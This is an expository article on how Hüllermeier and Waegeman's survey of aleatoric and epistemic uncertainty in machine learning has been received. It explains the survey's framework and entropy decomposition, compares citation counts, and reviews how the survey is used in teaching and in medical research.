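# Reception and influence of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey of uncertainty in machine learning

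## What does the survey say, and which of its ideas were already known?

A machine learning system uses past examples to predict the outcome of new cases, and its predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may be partly random, in which case even a perfect model could offer only probabilities, or the system may have had too little information to find the best model. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, a die, and the second epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's fifty-page survey, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (2021), is a standard reference for the distinction.

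Eyke Hüllermeier was a computer scientist at Paderborn University when the survey appeared. By June 2024 he had moved to LMU Munich, and that month he gave a talk titled *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2024). Willem Waegeman works on data analysis and mathematical modelling at Ghent University in Belgium. The two have continued to write together, for instance on *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, with Bengs. They first posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv in October 2019 (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) and revised it there twice in 2020. The journal *Machine Learning* received it on 26 March 2020, accepted it on 2 January 2021 and published it online on 8 March 2021 (volume 110, pages 457–506).

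The survey introduces the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by comparing two questions. The first is whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and the second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary settles the second question (the word means head), but even the best possible model of a fair coin gives only probabilities, unless one allows for Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that knows the state of every particle. On this account, epistemic uncertainty is the part of the total uncertainty that further information could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain.

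Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, as Bayesian statisticians often argue, that the source of a system's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the system has to decide now. It matters when the system can decline to answer or collect more data. They borrow an illustration from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, who wrote in 2014 that a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give a best estimate of 20% that is uncertain because data is lacking. (Flach later edited the survey for the journal.) More observations would make the forecaster surer of the second estimate but wouldn't help with the first.

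### Three predictors and two gaps

The survey gives these intuitions a place in the standard theory of supervised learning, where an algorithm receives pairs of inputs and outcomes, say patients' test results and their diagnoses. The theory treats the pairs as independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. A loss function scores each error, and the risk of a model is its expected loss over that distribution. The algorithm searches within a class of models that someone has chosen beforehand, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain shape. Hüllermeier and Waegeman then compare three predictors:

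- f*, the pointwise Bayes predictor, makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each input separately, given the true probabilities of the outcomes for that input. The choice of model class does not restrict it.
- h* is the model with the lowest risk within the chosen class.
- ĥ is the model that the algorithm actually produces from its training data, for instance the one with the lowest average loss on those data.

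Even f* will often be wrong, because the input seldom determines the outcome. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The gap between f* and h* comes from the choice of hypothesis class, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman call uncertainty about it model uncertainty. The gap between h* and ĥ comes from limited data, and they call uncertainty about it approximation uncertainty. Both types are epistemic.

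Suppose, for example, that the true relationship is a curve and the chosen class contains only straight lines. Then f* follows the curve, h* is the best straight line, and ĥ is the line fitted to the twenty available points. With more points, ĥ moves towards h*, and approximation uncertainty vanishes in the limit. More points don't reduce model uncertainty, the gap between f* and h*, because h* is still a straight line. Model uncertainty is reducible only in the sense that someone could choose a better class.

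The survey offers little help in measuring model uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it very difficult to capture, since one would have to express uncertainty about which of many candidate hypothesis classes is the right one, and they do not think such an analysis is feasible in practice. For very flexible methods such as neural networks, they argue that one can safely assume h* is close to f*, so model uncertainty nearly disappears, but approximation uncertainty tends to be high for these methods, especially where data are sparse.

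Some of the survey's terms have different meanings elsewhere. Learning theory had long divided a model's excess error into the same two parts, called approximation error and estimation error, but there "approximation" refers to the gap between f* and h*, whereas the survey uses the word for the gap between h* and ĥ. In deep learning, "model uncertainty" often means uncertainty about a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017). In the survey's terms, this is a special case of approximation uncertainty. The journal version includes a footnote warning of the confusion.

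### Irreducible relative to what?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit that the line they draw between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty looks blurry, because "reducible" can mean several things. They illustrate this with a figure. In its left half, points from two classes lie along a single feature and overlap in the middle, so a new point there could belong to either class. More points of the same sort would only confirm the overlap, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the right half, a second feature separates the classes cleanly and removes the uncertainty that was irreducible with one feature.

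Adding a feature makes a model harder to fit and means it needs more data, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect it to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that both notions depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the underlying distribution. Changing the setting can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty or the reverse. They cite the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

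The setting can also change without anyone choosing to change it. One can estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses and put a confidence interval around the estimate. But if somebody may swap the coin between tosses, or if a new rule allows a toss to count as invalid, there is no longer a basis for estimating the bias or the uncertainty. The survey mentions practical examples such as data streams whose distribution drifts and classification problems in which old categories disappear and new ones emerge.

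### The entropy decomposition

Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty requires more than a single set of predicted probabilities. An ordinary neural network outputs a probability for each class but no indication of how far to trust those probabilities. A Bayesian method keeps many candidate models, weights each by how well it agrees with the data and with prior assumptions, and averages their predictions. The average alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. For example, the averaged probability of heads is one half whether a coin is certainly fair or every bias is equally likely.

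The remedy is to look at the models before averaging them. The survey's best-known formula for this comes from Depeweg and colleagues, who wanted it for reinforcement learning. There, a system learns by acting, and an engineer may want to treat the risk from a faulty model differently from the risk due to chance. The related paper *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) derives the same decomposition from active learning, the practice of choosing which data to collect next.

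The formula uses Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin certain to land heads has 0. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the models' predictions and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each model's own prediction and average those entropies. This is the aleatoric part, because fixing one model removes any doubt about which model is right.
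3. Subtract the second number from the first. The remainder is the epistemic part.

Suppose that two equally credible models assign heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.469 bits and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. If both models instead assign 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. The table adds the case in which every bias of the coin is equally likely.

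| What the models predict for heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model 0.9, the other 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Both models 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every value from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |

The epistemic part equals the mutual information, which is how much seeing the outcome would reveal about which model is right. In the first row, if a toss lands heads, the model that gave heads a probability of 0.9 becomes nine times as credible as its rival, and the doubt about which model is right falls from 1 bit to 0.469. In the second row, the models agree, so a toss provides no evidence for one over the other. In the third row, the uncertainty comes out as mostly aleatoric, even though the state looks like complete ignorance about the coin. Later critics objected to the formula on similar grounds.

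In practice, the survey replaces the full Bayesian calculation with an ensemble, a modest number of separately trained models whose predictions approximate those of all the candidates. This version comes from a 2020 work by Mohammad Hossein Shaker and Hüllermeier that used decision trees, so the method does not depend on neural networks. For numerical predictions, the survey uses variance instead of entropy, treating variance from noise as aleatoric and variance from uncertainty about the model's parameters as epistemic.

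### Can one distribution express ignorance?

The survey covers the decomposition in about a page, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman have some reservations about the Bayesian view behind it. They argue that a probability distribution is a natural way to describe chance but an awkward way to describe ignorance. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one possibility means lowering that of another. With a plain list of possibilities, one can add another without changing the rest, and a longer list means less knowledge.

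The usual way to express complete ignorance is to give every possibility the same probability. But this does not distinguish ignorance about a coin from knowledge that the coin is fair, which the statistician Ronald Fisher called "two quite different states of knowledge". The resulting probabilities also depend on how one describes the problem. For example, someone who knows only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 centimetres knows only that its volume is between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres. If they treat every length as equally likely, there is an even chance that the volume is below 3.4 cubic centimetres, but if they treat every volume as equally likely, the halfway point is 4.5.

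A distribution over the unknown probability itself keeps the information that averaging destroys, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman see no obvious way to turn its spread into a number. Entropy ignores where the probability mass lies. For example, a density spread evenly over the middle half of the scale has the same entropy as one spread evenly over the two outer quarters, although the first describes a roughly fair coin and the second a coin with a marked bias in an unknown direction. This example corrects a slip in the survey's own version, where the second density integrates to 2 instead of 1. Variance does distinguish the two densities, but it is not highest for the uniform distribution, which one might expect to represent the least knowledge.

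One alternative is the credal set, a set of probability distributions any of which might be the right one. Suppose someone knows only that the chance of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The survey reproduces two older formulas, and in both the total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set, here 1 bit. In the first, the epistemic part is the difference between the highest and the lowest entropy, which is 0.531 bits. The second starts from the probability that the set leaves uncommitted. At least 0.1 must go to heads and at least 0.1 to tails, which leaves 0.8 uncommitted and makes the epistemic part 0.8 bits. If the chance of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, all the uncertainty is epistemic under both formulas, whereas the entropy decomposition with equal weights made it mostly aleatoric.

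The survey also reports an objection to sets from the philosopher Daniel Lassiter. A learner that starts from the set of all possible prior beliefs never learns anything, because some of those beliefs are so extreme that no finite amount of data will shift them. Excluding the extreme beliefs solves the problem, but where to draw the line is arbitrary. Lassiter prefers distributions over distributions, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman leave the dispute open.

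The survey is useful largely because it puts these traditions in one notation. It covers Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, ensembles, credal classifiers and conformal prediction, a technique from classical statistics that tests each possible outcome and returns the set of those it cannot reject. That set contains the true outcome with a probability fixed in advance, say 95%, provided that the order of the observations carries no information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say it is not clear to them how aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fit into conformal prediction.

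### What was already known

Very little of this was new in 2019. For the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Stephen Hora, who used it in a 1996 paper on hazardous waste management, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote for structural engineers. From the theory of credal sets, they cite Ronald Yager's 1983 distinction between conflict and non-specificity, which they regard as the same distinction under other names. They credit Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal with advocating the distinction in deep learning in 2017, and with a way to train a network to estimate the noise in its data.

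Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that, to the best of their knowledge, *Reliable Classification*, a 2014 paper by Senge, Bösner and colleagues, was the first to explicitly motivate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. The paper was written with medical diagnosis in mind, and Hüllermeier was its corresponding author. The claim depends largely on the word "explicitly", since Kull and Flach made a very similar point the same year, and Hüllermeier and Klaus Brinker had already separated "conflict" from "ignorance" in 2008. The method of Senge and colleagues gives each of two outcomes a degree of plausibility, and the two degrees need not add up to 1. Before any data arrive, both outcomes are fully plausible and the uncertainty is wholly epistemic. As tosses of a fair coin accumulate, epistemic uncertainty falls to 0 and aleatoric uncertainty rises to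 1.

The survey's own contribution is mostly its arrangement of known ideas, which is normal for an introduction. It names two gaps between three predictors, links those gaps to epistemic uncertainty, and treats set-based methods as seriously as Bayesian ones.

### Problems the survey leaves open

Hüllermeier and Waegeman end by describing a field "far from being settled", in which new measures of uncertainty appear regularly and some are rather ad hoc. They would like to see a measure of total uncertainty, and its division into two parts, derived from basic principles, as others had done for entropy. Without such a derivation, they were left with two formulas for credal sets that give different values, 0.531 and 0.8 bits, for the same state of knowledge.

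Testing is a second difficulty. A data set records what happened but not how uncertain a good forecaster should have been, so researchers have no correct answer to check an uncertainty estimate against. They instead test indirectly, for example by letting a classifier skip the cases it is least certain about and seeing whether its accuracy on the rest improves. Such a test can show that a measure is useful for deciding when to abstain, but not that the division into aleatoric and epistemic parts is right, since a single undivided score could also pass.

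Hüllermeier and Waegeman also criticise most methods for assuming that the chosen class of models contains one that fits the data, an assumption their own framework makes easy. These methods therefore neglect model uncertainty, although misspecified models are common in practice. Even the approach of Senge and colleagues always treats the best available model as fully plausible, however badly it fits. The survey suggests letting that model's plausibility fall below 1 and treating the shortfall as a sign that the whole class is wrong, but does not develop the idea. A similar assumption, that all possible outcomes are known from the start, fails whenever a system meets a kind of case that was absent from its training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman could cite only some first proposals for dealing with this.

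## How widely is the survey cited and taught, and which of its terms spread?

The survey is Waegeman's most cited work. A bibliographic site's page on him, Exaly's *Willem Waegeman* (2024), listed 487 citations for it on 1 February 2024, less than three years after the journal published it. His second most cited paper, on measuring how many microbes of each kind a sample contains, had 273. The survey accounted for almost a sixth of the 3,077 citations to the 89 papers listed.

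The page *Eyke Hüllermeier* on Academic Influence, a site that ranks scholars, places the survey fourth among Hüllermeier's publications, with 437 citations, behind three papers from 2008 and 2010 on classification and ranking. The page is undated, but the counts are probably from 2023, because the newest paper listed is from that year and had only 27 citations.

That page also lists the survey twice. The second entry, dated 2019 and subtitled "A Tutorial Introduction", has another 65 citations. The first preprint apparently had this subtitle, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman had changed by the revision of April 2020. Together the two entries have 502 citations, which would move the survey up to third place. Counting only the main entry understates the survey's citations by about an eighth.

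### Why the counts differ

The page that lists 502 citations is probably older than Exaly's February 2024 count of 487, even though citation counts normally only grow. The most likely reason is that the two sites search different sets of publications for citations. The same gap appears for other papers that Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote together.

| Paper | Exaly, February 2024 | Academic Influence, probably 2023 |
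|---|---|---|
| The survey | 487 | 502 (two entries) |
| On label dependence and loss minimization (2012) | 215 | 295 |
| Multi-target prediction | 55 | 57 |
| Regret analysis for performance metrics (2010) | 24 | 51 |
| Consistency of probabilistic classifier trees (2016) | 7 | 18 |

Exaly also leaves out *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, a NeurIPS paper that Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote with Viktor Bengs, though Academic Influence includes it. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences like NeurIPS, so a database that covers them poorly will miss many citations from the survey's main audience. 487 is therefore better read as a minimum.

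Some sites also leave out some citations. Rankless' *Willem Waegeman* uses data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, but counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. It lists about 3,200 citations to Waegeman for 96 papers. Such a filter lowers the counts most for recent work, because the papers that cite it are often too new to have been cited themselves.

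The lowest count comes from the portal of MaRDI, a German initiative for mathematical research data. Its entry for the survey lists 19 related items, which appear to be citing works. The number is small because the portal focuses on mathematics, and the survey's total is at least 25 times as high. None of these figures is recent, and the survey has presumably gathered many more citations since early 2024.

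### Who cites it?

The MaRDI list is too small and too mathematical to serve as a sample, but it shows that the survey has reached fields far from computer science. Judging by their titles, about nine of the 19 works belong to physics, engineering or scientific computing. These include two on elastic materials, one on elastic materials in electric fields, one on fluid flow and one on the growth of structure in the universe. Two more works are medical, including one on a method for outlining lymphomas in PET-CT scans. The remaining eight are about machine learning, logic or decision-making.

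At least one of the 19 is by Hüllermeier himself, on how to measure uncertainty in active learning. Self-citation is common and cannot account for hundreds of citations, but it means a raw count slightly overstates the survey's reach.

A citation count also doesn't show why a paper was cited. An author may cite the survey because a method in it was useful, because its account of uncertainty seems mistaken, or because they need a reference for the word "epistemic" when they first use it. Introductory surveys are often cited for the last reason. For example, in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of summer school slides, Hüllermeier (2026) cites the survey for the statement that it is meaningful to distinguish different sources and types of uncertainty, and then gives the two definitions. For the methods and criticisms that fill the rest of the slides, he cites other, mostly newer papers.

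### Talks, seminars and courses

Much of the teaching based on the survey comes from Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves. On 17 March 2021, nine days after the journal put the survey online, Hüllermeier gave a talk with the same main title at the German Data Science Days in Munich. Later that year, he and Waegeman had a spotlight presentation at a workshop of ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The workshop was about distribution-free methods, which quantify uncertainty without assuming that the data follow a distribution of a particular shape.

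The talks continued in most of the following years. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, addressed a conference in Brighton. In 2023 Hüllermeier, Bengs and Waegeman, who wrote the *Pitfalls* paper, gave a morning tutorial at a European machine learning conference in Turin. Their announcement, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2023), described it as suitable for anyone with a general knowledge of common techniques. Waegeman gave another tutorial at the Arctic University of Norway in 2025, according to *Lab News*, the news page of BioML lab, his research group in Ghent. In July 2026 Hüllermeier and Waegeman taught a course together over several days at the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence in Vienna.

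These events show that conference and summer-school organisers want the subject taught and consider the two authors suitable teachers. They are weaker evidence of whether others would choose the survey as a text.

The Vienna course also shows how the authors' presentation has changed. The survey's main examples of why the distinction matters were systems that may decline to answer and systems that may ask for more data. Hüllermeier adds the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts to win as much as possible over many rounds. Suppose two machines have each paid out half the time, one over a thousand rounds and the other over two. The next round is about equally unpredictable on both, but the second machine may be much better than the first, so it is worth trying again. The estimated payouts alone don't show this, because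 they are the same for both machines.

The distinction looks harder to apply in a second new example than it did with the survey's coin and Swahili word. Students are asked to continue a list of numbers that begins 116, 304, 194, 341. Each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971. The list in the slides ends with 156, so the next number is certain to be 74. But the numbers look random, and a learner who doesn't know the rule could reasonably treat the uncertainty as aleatoric. Hüllermeier concludes that a learner who does not know how the data arise cannot know exactly how much of its uncertainty is aleatoric.

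Independent teaching is better evidence of influence, and there are at least two instances. In 2022 the TransferLab of appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes AI in industry, held a seminar that it described as "mainly based on" the survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman. Besides the two definitions, the seminar covered calibration (whether events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time), likelihood-based methods, conformal prediction, and the less familiar methods from outside probability theory, with their advantages and disadvantages. The organisers evidently used the survey as a guide to the field.

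The other is Payong's *Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning Models*, a tutorial on the blog of Paperspace, a company that rents out computing power. It lists the survey as its only reference. A company blog has little scholarly authority, but it shows what an ordinary practitioner may learn. The tutorial's definition of aleatoric uncertainty is worded much like the survey's. Both describe it as variability "in the outcome of an experiment" and illustrate it with coin tosses.

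The tutorial then misapplies the distinction. Its example of aleatoric uncertainty is a house-price model that does badly on a house with unusual features absent from the training data. By the survey's definitions, this uncertainty is largely epistemic, since data on similar houses would reduce it. Payong's formula for aleatoric uncertainty has a related problem, because it uses the differences between the true values and the model's predictions, which include the model's own mistakes as well as the noise. If prices scatter around their true average with a variance of 4, and a poorly trained model's predictions are always 3 away from that average, the average squared difference is 4 + 9 = 13. Someone using the formula would report all 13 as irreducible, although better training could remove 9.

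### Who spread the vocabulary?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman credited Senge and colleagues with first motivating the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) also names a 2012 work by Lawrence, and dates the terms' rise in popularity to publications by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017.

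Kendall and Gal had already defined both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty two years before the survey's first preprint. The abstract of their *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model, which enough data can explain away.

Kendall and Gal also offered a practical method. One reviewer, whose report NIPS (2017) published with the paper, called the basic idea very simple. The network predicts the variance of its own output to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and averaging over the possible values of its parameters captures epistemic uncertainty. The reviewer noted that methods for each already existed, but considered this the first to handle both. It gave the best results on the two benchmarks that Kendall and Gal tried, so engineers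 who wanted those results had a reason to adopt the vocabulary along with the method.

Most people who cite Hüllermeier on this subject cite the survey, and being first to make the case seems to have mattered much less. On the Academic Influence page, the 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues has 109 citations after about nine years, roughly a fifth of what the survey gathered in four. Hüllermeier's other papers with "epistemic" in the title also have few citations. One from 2018 on classification with several categories has 18, one from 2019 on choosing training examples has 21, and the 2020 paper on random forests that supplied the survey's ensemble method has 33.

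The survey therefore came too late to have started the trend, but it probably brought the terms to researchers whose methods or subjects the deep learning papers did not cover. Kendall and Gal wrote about neural networks that interpret images, while the survey also covers Gaussian processes, a method that fits a whole distribution of curves to the data. One of the works on MaRDI's list applies Gaussian processes to cosmology, and for that purpose a general introduction in a journal is a more natural reference than a conference paper on computer vision. The range of fields on the list fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that authors copy references from each other.

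### Which of the survey's terms caught on?

The survey divides uncertainty into "aleatoric", which it describes as irreducible, and "epistemic", which it describes as reducible. It calls the two gaps that make up epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty" and "approximation uncertainty". It also mentions in passing that people call the two main kinds "statistical" and "systematic". The table shows which of these terms appear in one text from before the survey and three from after it.

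| Text | More information reduces only the epistemic part | "Approximation uncertainty" | "Statistical" for aleatoric | "Systematic" for epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal, abstract (2017) | Yes | No | No | No |
| appliedAI, seminar description (2022) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payong, tutorial | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hüllermeier, summer school slides (2026) | Yes | Once, in brackets | Yes | Yes |

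The gloss about reducibility is very common, but that isn't evidence of the survey's influence, because Kendall and Gal had already used it in 2017. "Approximation uncertainty" would be much better evidence, because the survey uses the phrase in an unusual sense, but it is rarely used. Even Hüllermeier uses it only once in more than seventy slides, where he writes "(approximation) uncertainty" about the true model, with the parentheses making the qualifier optional.

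The idea behind the survey's narrower terms spread further than the terms did. In its description of the seminar on Hüllermeier and Waegeman, appliedAI gives two causes of epistemic uncertainty, a misspecified model and insufficient data, and two remedies, better models and more data. The two causes are the survey's two gaps in everyday language. This wording also avoids the term "model uncertainty", which is confusing because Kendall and Gal had already called all epistemic uncertainty "uncertainty in the model".

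Deep learning researchers also have less need for the narrower terms. If flexible networks have almost no model uncertainty, as the survey assumes, the remaining uncertainty about the predictor can simply be called "epistemic".

In the 2026 slides, Hüllermeier writes that uncertainty due to a model's bias is aleatoric if the class of models is fixed and epistemic if someone may change or extend the class. This follows from the survey's remark that the distinction depends on the setting, but it abandons the rule that both gaps are always epistemic.

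### "Statistical" and "systematic" in physics

The survey also calls aleatoric uncertainty "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty "systematic". These labels are more troublesome than its neglected ones, because physicists use the same words differently. In physics, statistical error comes from the scatter between readings and shrinks as readings accumulate. Systematic error is shared by all readings, for instance because the instrument is badly calibrated, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it. A physicist told that aleatoric uncertainty is "statistical" could therefore conclude that more data will remove it, whereas the survey uses the term for uncertainty that more data cannot remove.

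Suppose a laboratory weighs an object many times on the same scale. The readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 grams, and the scale's calibration may be off by half a gram. The uncertainty of the average due to scatter is 2 grams divided by the square root of the number of readings.

| Number of readings | Scatter of a single new reading | Uncertainty of the average due to scatter | Uncertainty due to calibration |
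|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 g | 2 g | 0.5 g |
| 100 | 2 g | 0.2 g | 0.5 g |
| 10,000 | 2 g | 0.02 g | 0.5 g |
| Physicist's name | — | Statistical | Systematic |
| Survey's category | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic |

The disagreement is in the third column. A physicist wants to know the object's weight, which is constant, and reports how far the average of the readings may be from it because of scatter. That figure falls from 2 grams to 0.02 grams with more readings. The survey is about predicting an individual outcome, such as the next reading, which will still scatter by 2 grams however well the laboratory knows the average. In the survey's terms, this scatter is aleatoric. The remaining doubt about the average is epistemic, because it is a lack of knowledge that more readings reduce, but physicists call it statistical.

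The labels fit the calibration error better. The laboratory doesn't know how far off the scale is, but could find out by weighing an object of known mass. The error is therefore epistemic as well as systematic, even though more readings on the same scale would not reduce it.

Physicists usually use "statistical error" to mean the uncertainty of an estimate, which behaves in the opposite way to the random scatter that the survey calls "statistical". The survey's wording can still be defended, since random scatter is the source of that error. The labels have persisted. Hüllermeier used "statistical" in Brighton in 2022 and both labels in Vienna in 2026, and Payong repeats "statistical" without a warning. Many of the survey's readers must have learned the physicists' meaning first, since MaRDI's list includes so many works from physics and engineering. Kendall and Gal avoided the problem in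 their abstract by referring to noise in the observations and uncertainty in the model.

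## How do medical and language-model researchers use the survey?

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful in medicine. If a computer's diagnosis is uncertain because its training data included few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), an experienced doctor may do better with the same records. If the records leave the diagnosis open (aleatoric uncertainty), a second reader will not help much, but a further test might. The six medical papers below all cite the survey, but they use it to very different extents.

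### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

In *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, Popat and Ive (2023) trained neural networks to detect dementia and depression from text. For dementia, they used 474 transcripts of people describing a drawing of a busy household scene. For depression, they used 813 hospital discharge summaries, each labelled independently by at least two medical teams.

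Popat and Ive reprint a two-panel figure from the survey, in which noughts and crosses stand for two classes and a question mark for a new case. In the left panel, the question mark lies where the classes overlap, so even the best boundary leaves its class in doubt. In the right panel, few points lie near the question mark, and several boundaries separate the classes equally well. They cite the survey only as the source of this figure, and cite Stephen Hora's 1996 paper on hazardous waste for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

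Their reading of the figure agrees with the survey. They write that a more reliable diagnostic test or additional sources of data can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which matches the survey's point about adding a feature. However, they also call epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty", by which they mean doubt about the network's parameters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn about this usage in a footnote.

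Popat and Ive then apply the entropy decomposition and refer the networks' most uncertain cases to a doctor. Their best ensemble classified 82.9% of the dementia transcripts correctly. When about 15% of the transcripts were referred, its accuracy on the rest passed 88.1%, the best earlier result they cite, although the earlier system classified every case. The total, aleatoric and epistemic measures all identified likely mistakes, so the gain did not depend on separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

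The dementia experiment also assumes that the doctor is always right. By the survey's reasoning, a doctor who sees only the transcript should struggle with the aleatoric cases too. The depression data allowed a more realistic test, because the teams disagreed about roughly a tenth of the summaries. Popat and Ive took the majority label as the truth and gave their simulated doctor the minority label, which made the doctor wrong on exactly the disputed cases. Referring cases by the network's uncertainty alone then did not clearly improve the combined performance of doctor and network. Performance improved when the network referred cases that it found uncertain but the teams agreed on. The experiment's design largely guaranteed this improvement, since the rule kept the disputed cases away from the doctor.

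### Is a probability of 0.443 irreducible?

Shayakhmetova, Tasbolatuly and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, rely on the survey more heavily and misread part of it. They used blood tests from 8,285 participants in a US health survey to predict allergic sensitisation, meaning antibodies in the blood against at least one of 19 allergens. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. The main table sorts people into nine groups by their total IgE antibody level and the share of their white blood cells that are eosinophils.

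Shayakhmetova and colleagues cite the survey for the two kinds of uncertainty. In their group with medium IgE and normal eosinophils, the estimated probability of sensitisation is 0.443. They call this figure irreducible because biology produces both sensitised and non-sensitised people with these readings. They call the wide interval around the estimate for a group of only 36 people epistemic because a larger sample would narrow it.

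The second reading is correct. The first holds only for someone restricted to those two measurements, and Shayakhmetova and colleagues themselves mention a further test, which measures the antibodies against each allergen. Because that test defines the outcome, it would remove all the uncertainty. The survey covers this case with an example in which a second feature separates two overlapping classes.

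Smaller changes would also reduce the uncertainty. The medium band runs from 26.0 to 97.7 units of IgE, and the table gives everyone in it with normal eosinophils the same probability. Using the exact reading might separate some of these people. Other information also helps. Across the study's whole sample, learning that a person has asthma raises the probability of sensitisation from 0.472 to 0.651.

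Three of the nine groups show how the two kinds of uncertainty can differ. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, using the entropy formula and the standard approximation for the error of a proportion.

| IgE and eosinophils | People | Probability of sensitisation | Entropy of the outcome | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium IgE, normal eosinophils | 2,210 | 0.443 | 0.991 bits | ±0.021 |
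| High IgE, mildly raised eosinophils | 724 | 0.868 | 0.563 bits | ±0.025 |
| Low IgE, markedly raised eosinophils | 36 | 0.132 | 0.563 bits | ±0.111 |

The outcome is equally unpredictable in the last two groups, but the estimate for the 36 people is more than four times as imprecise. The first group has the least predictable outcome and the most precise estimate. Shayakhmetova and colleagues get this wrong when they write that a probability near 0.44 has a wider interval than one near 0.87. They seem to have assumed that a probability close to one half must also be poorly known, a confusion the distinction should prevent.

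They also suggest that more data might move the 36 people out of the low-risk category, which ends at 0.40. This is unlikely, because the top of the interval is about 0.24.

### How consistently do medical papers define the terms?

The most systematic evidence comes from *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers on biosignals, such as electrical recordings of the brain and heart. The review found that definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty varied and that some were incomplete. The papers were also inconsistent or vague about how they turned a model's predictions into a measure of uncertainty. Several used the variance of the predicted probabilities to measure epistemic uncertainty, but one study of heart recordings used such a variance to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

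De Jong and colleagues cite the survey for the basic distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and give their own definitions, which mostly agree with it. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to a misspecified model, a poor approximation or too few training samples, which covers both sources of epistemic uncertainty that the survey describes. They also note that filtering a signal more aggressively, or using fewer features, reduces epistemic uncertainty but increases aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same argument about adding a feature, which has the opposite effect.

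De Jong and colleagues' definition of aleatoric uncertainty is too strong. They write that under aleatoric uncertainty a human could not predict better than the model either. That is true of a neurologist who sees only the same recording, but not of one who has also examined the patient. They partly allow for this when they recommend making another recording or collecting more information in such cases.

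Disagreement between doctors can count as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, depending on its cause. Werthen-Brabants, Dhaene and Deschrijver (2025), in *The role of trustworthy and reliable AI for multiple sclerosis*, illustrate epistemic uncertainty with equally trained experts who disagree about a patient's prognosis. Popat and Ive list doctors' mistakes and ambiguous data, two common causes of such disagreement, under aleatoric uncertainty. More experience could lead the experts to agree if they differ because each has seen different patients, but not if the patient's records support several prognoses. Werthen-Brabants and colleagues work at Ghent University, as Waegeman does, and cite the survey only to define the two types of uncertainty.

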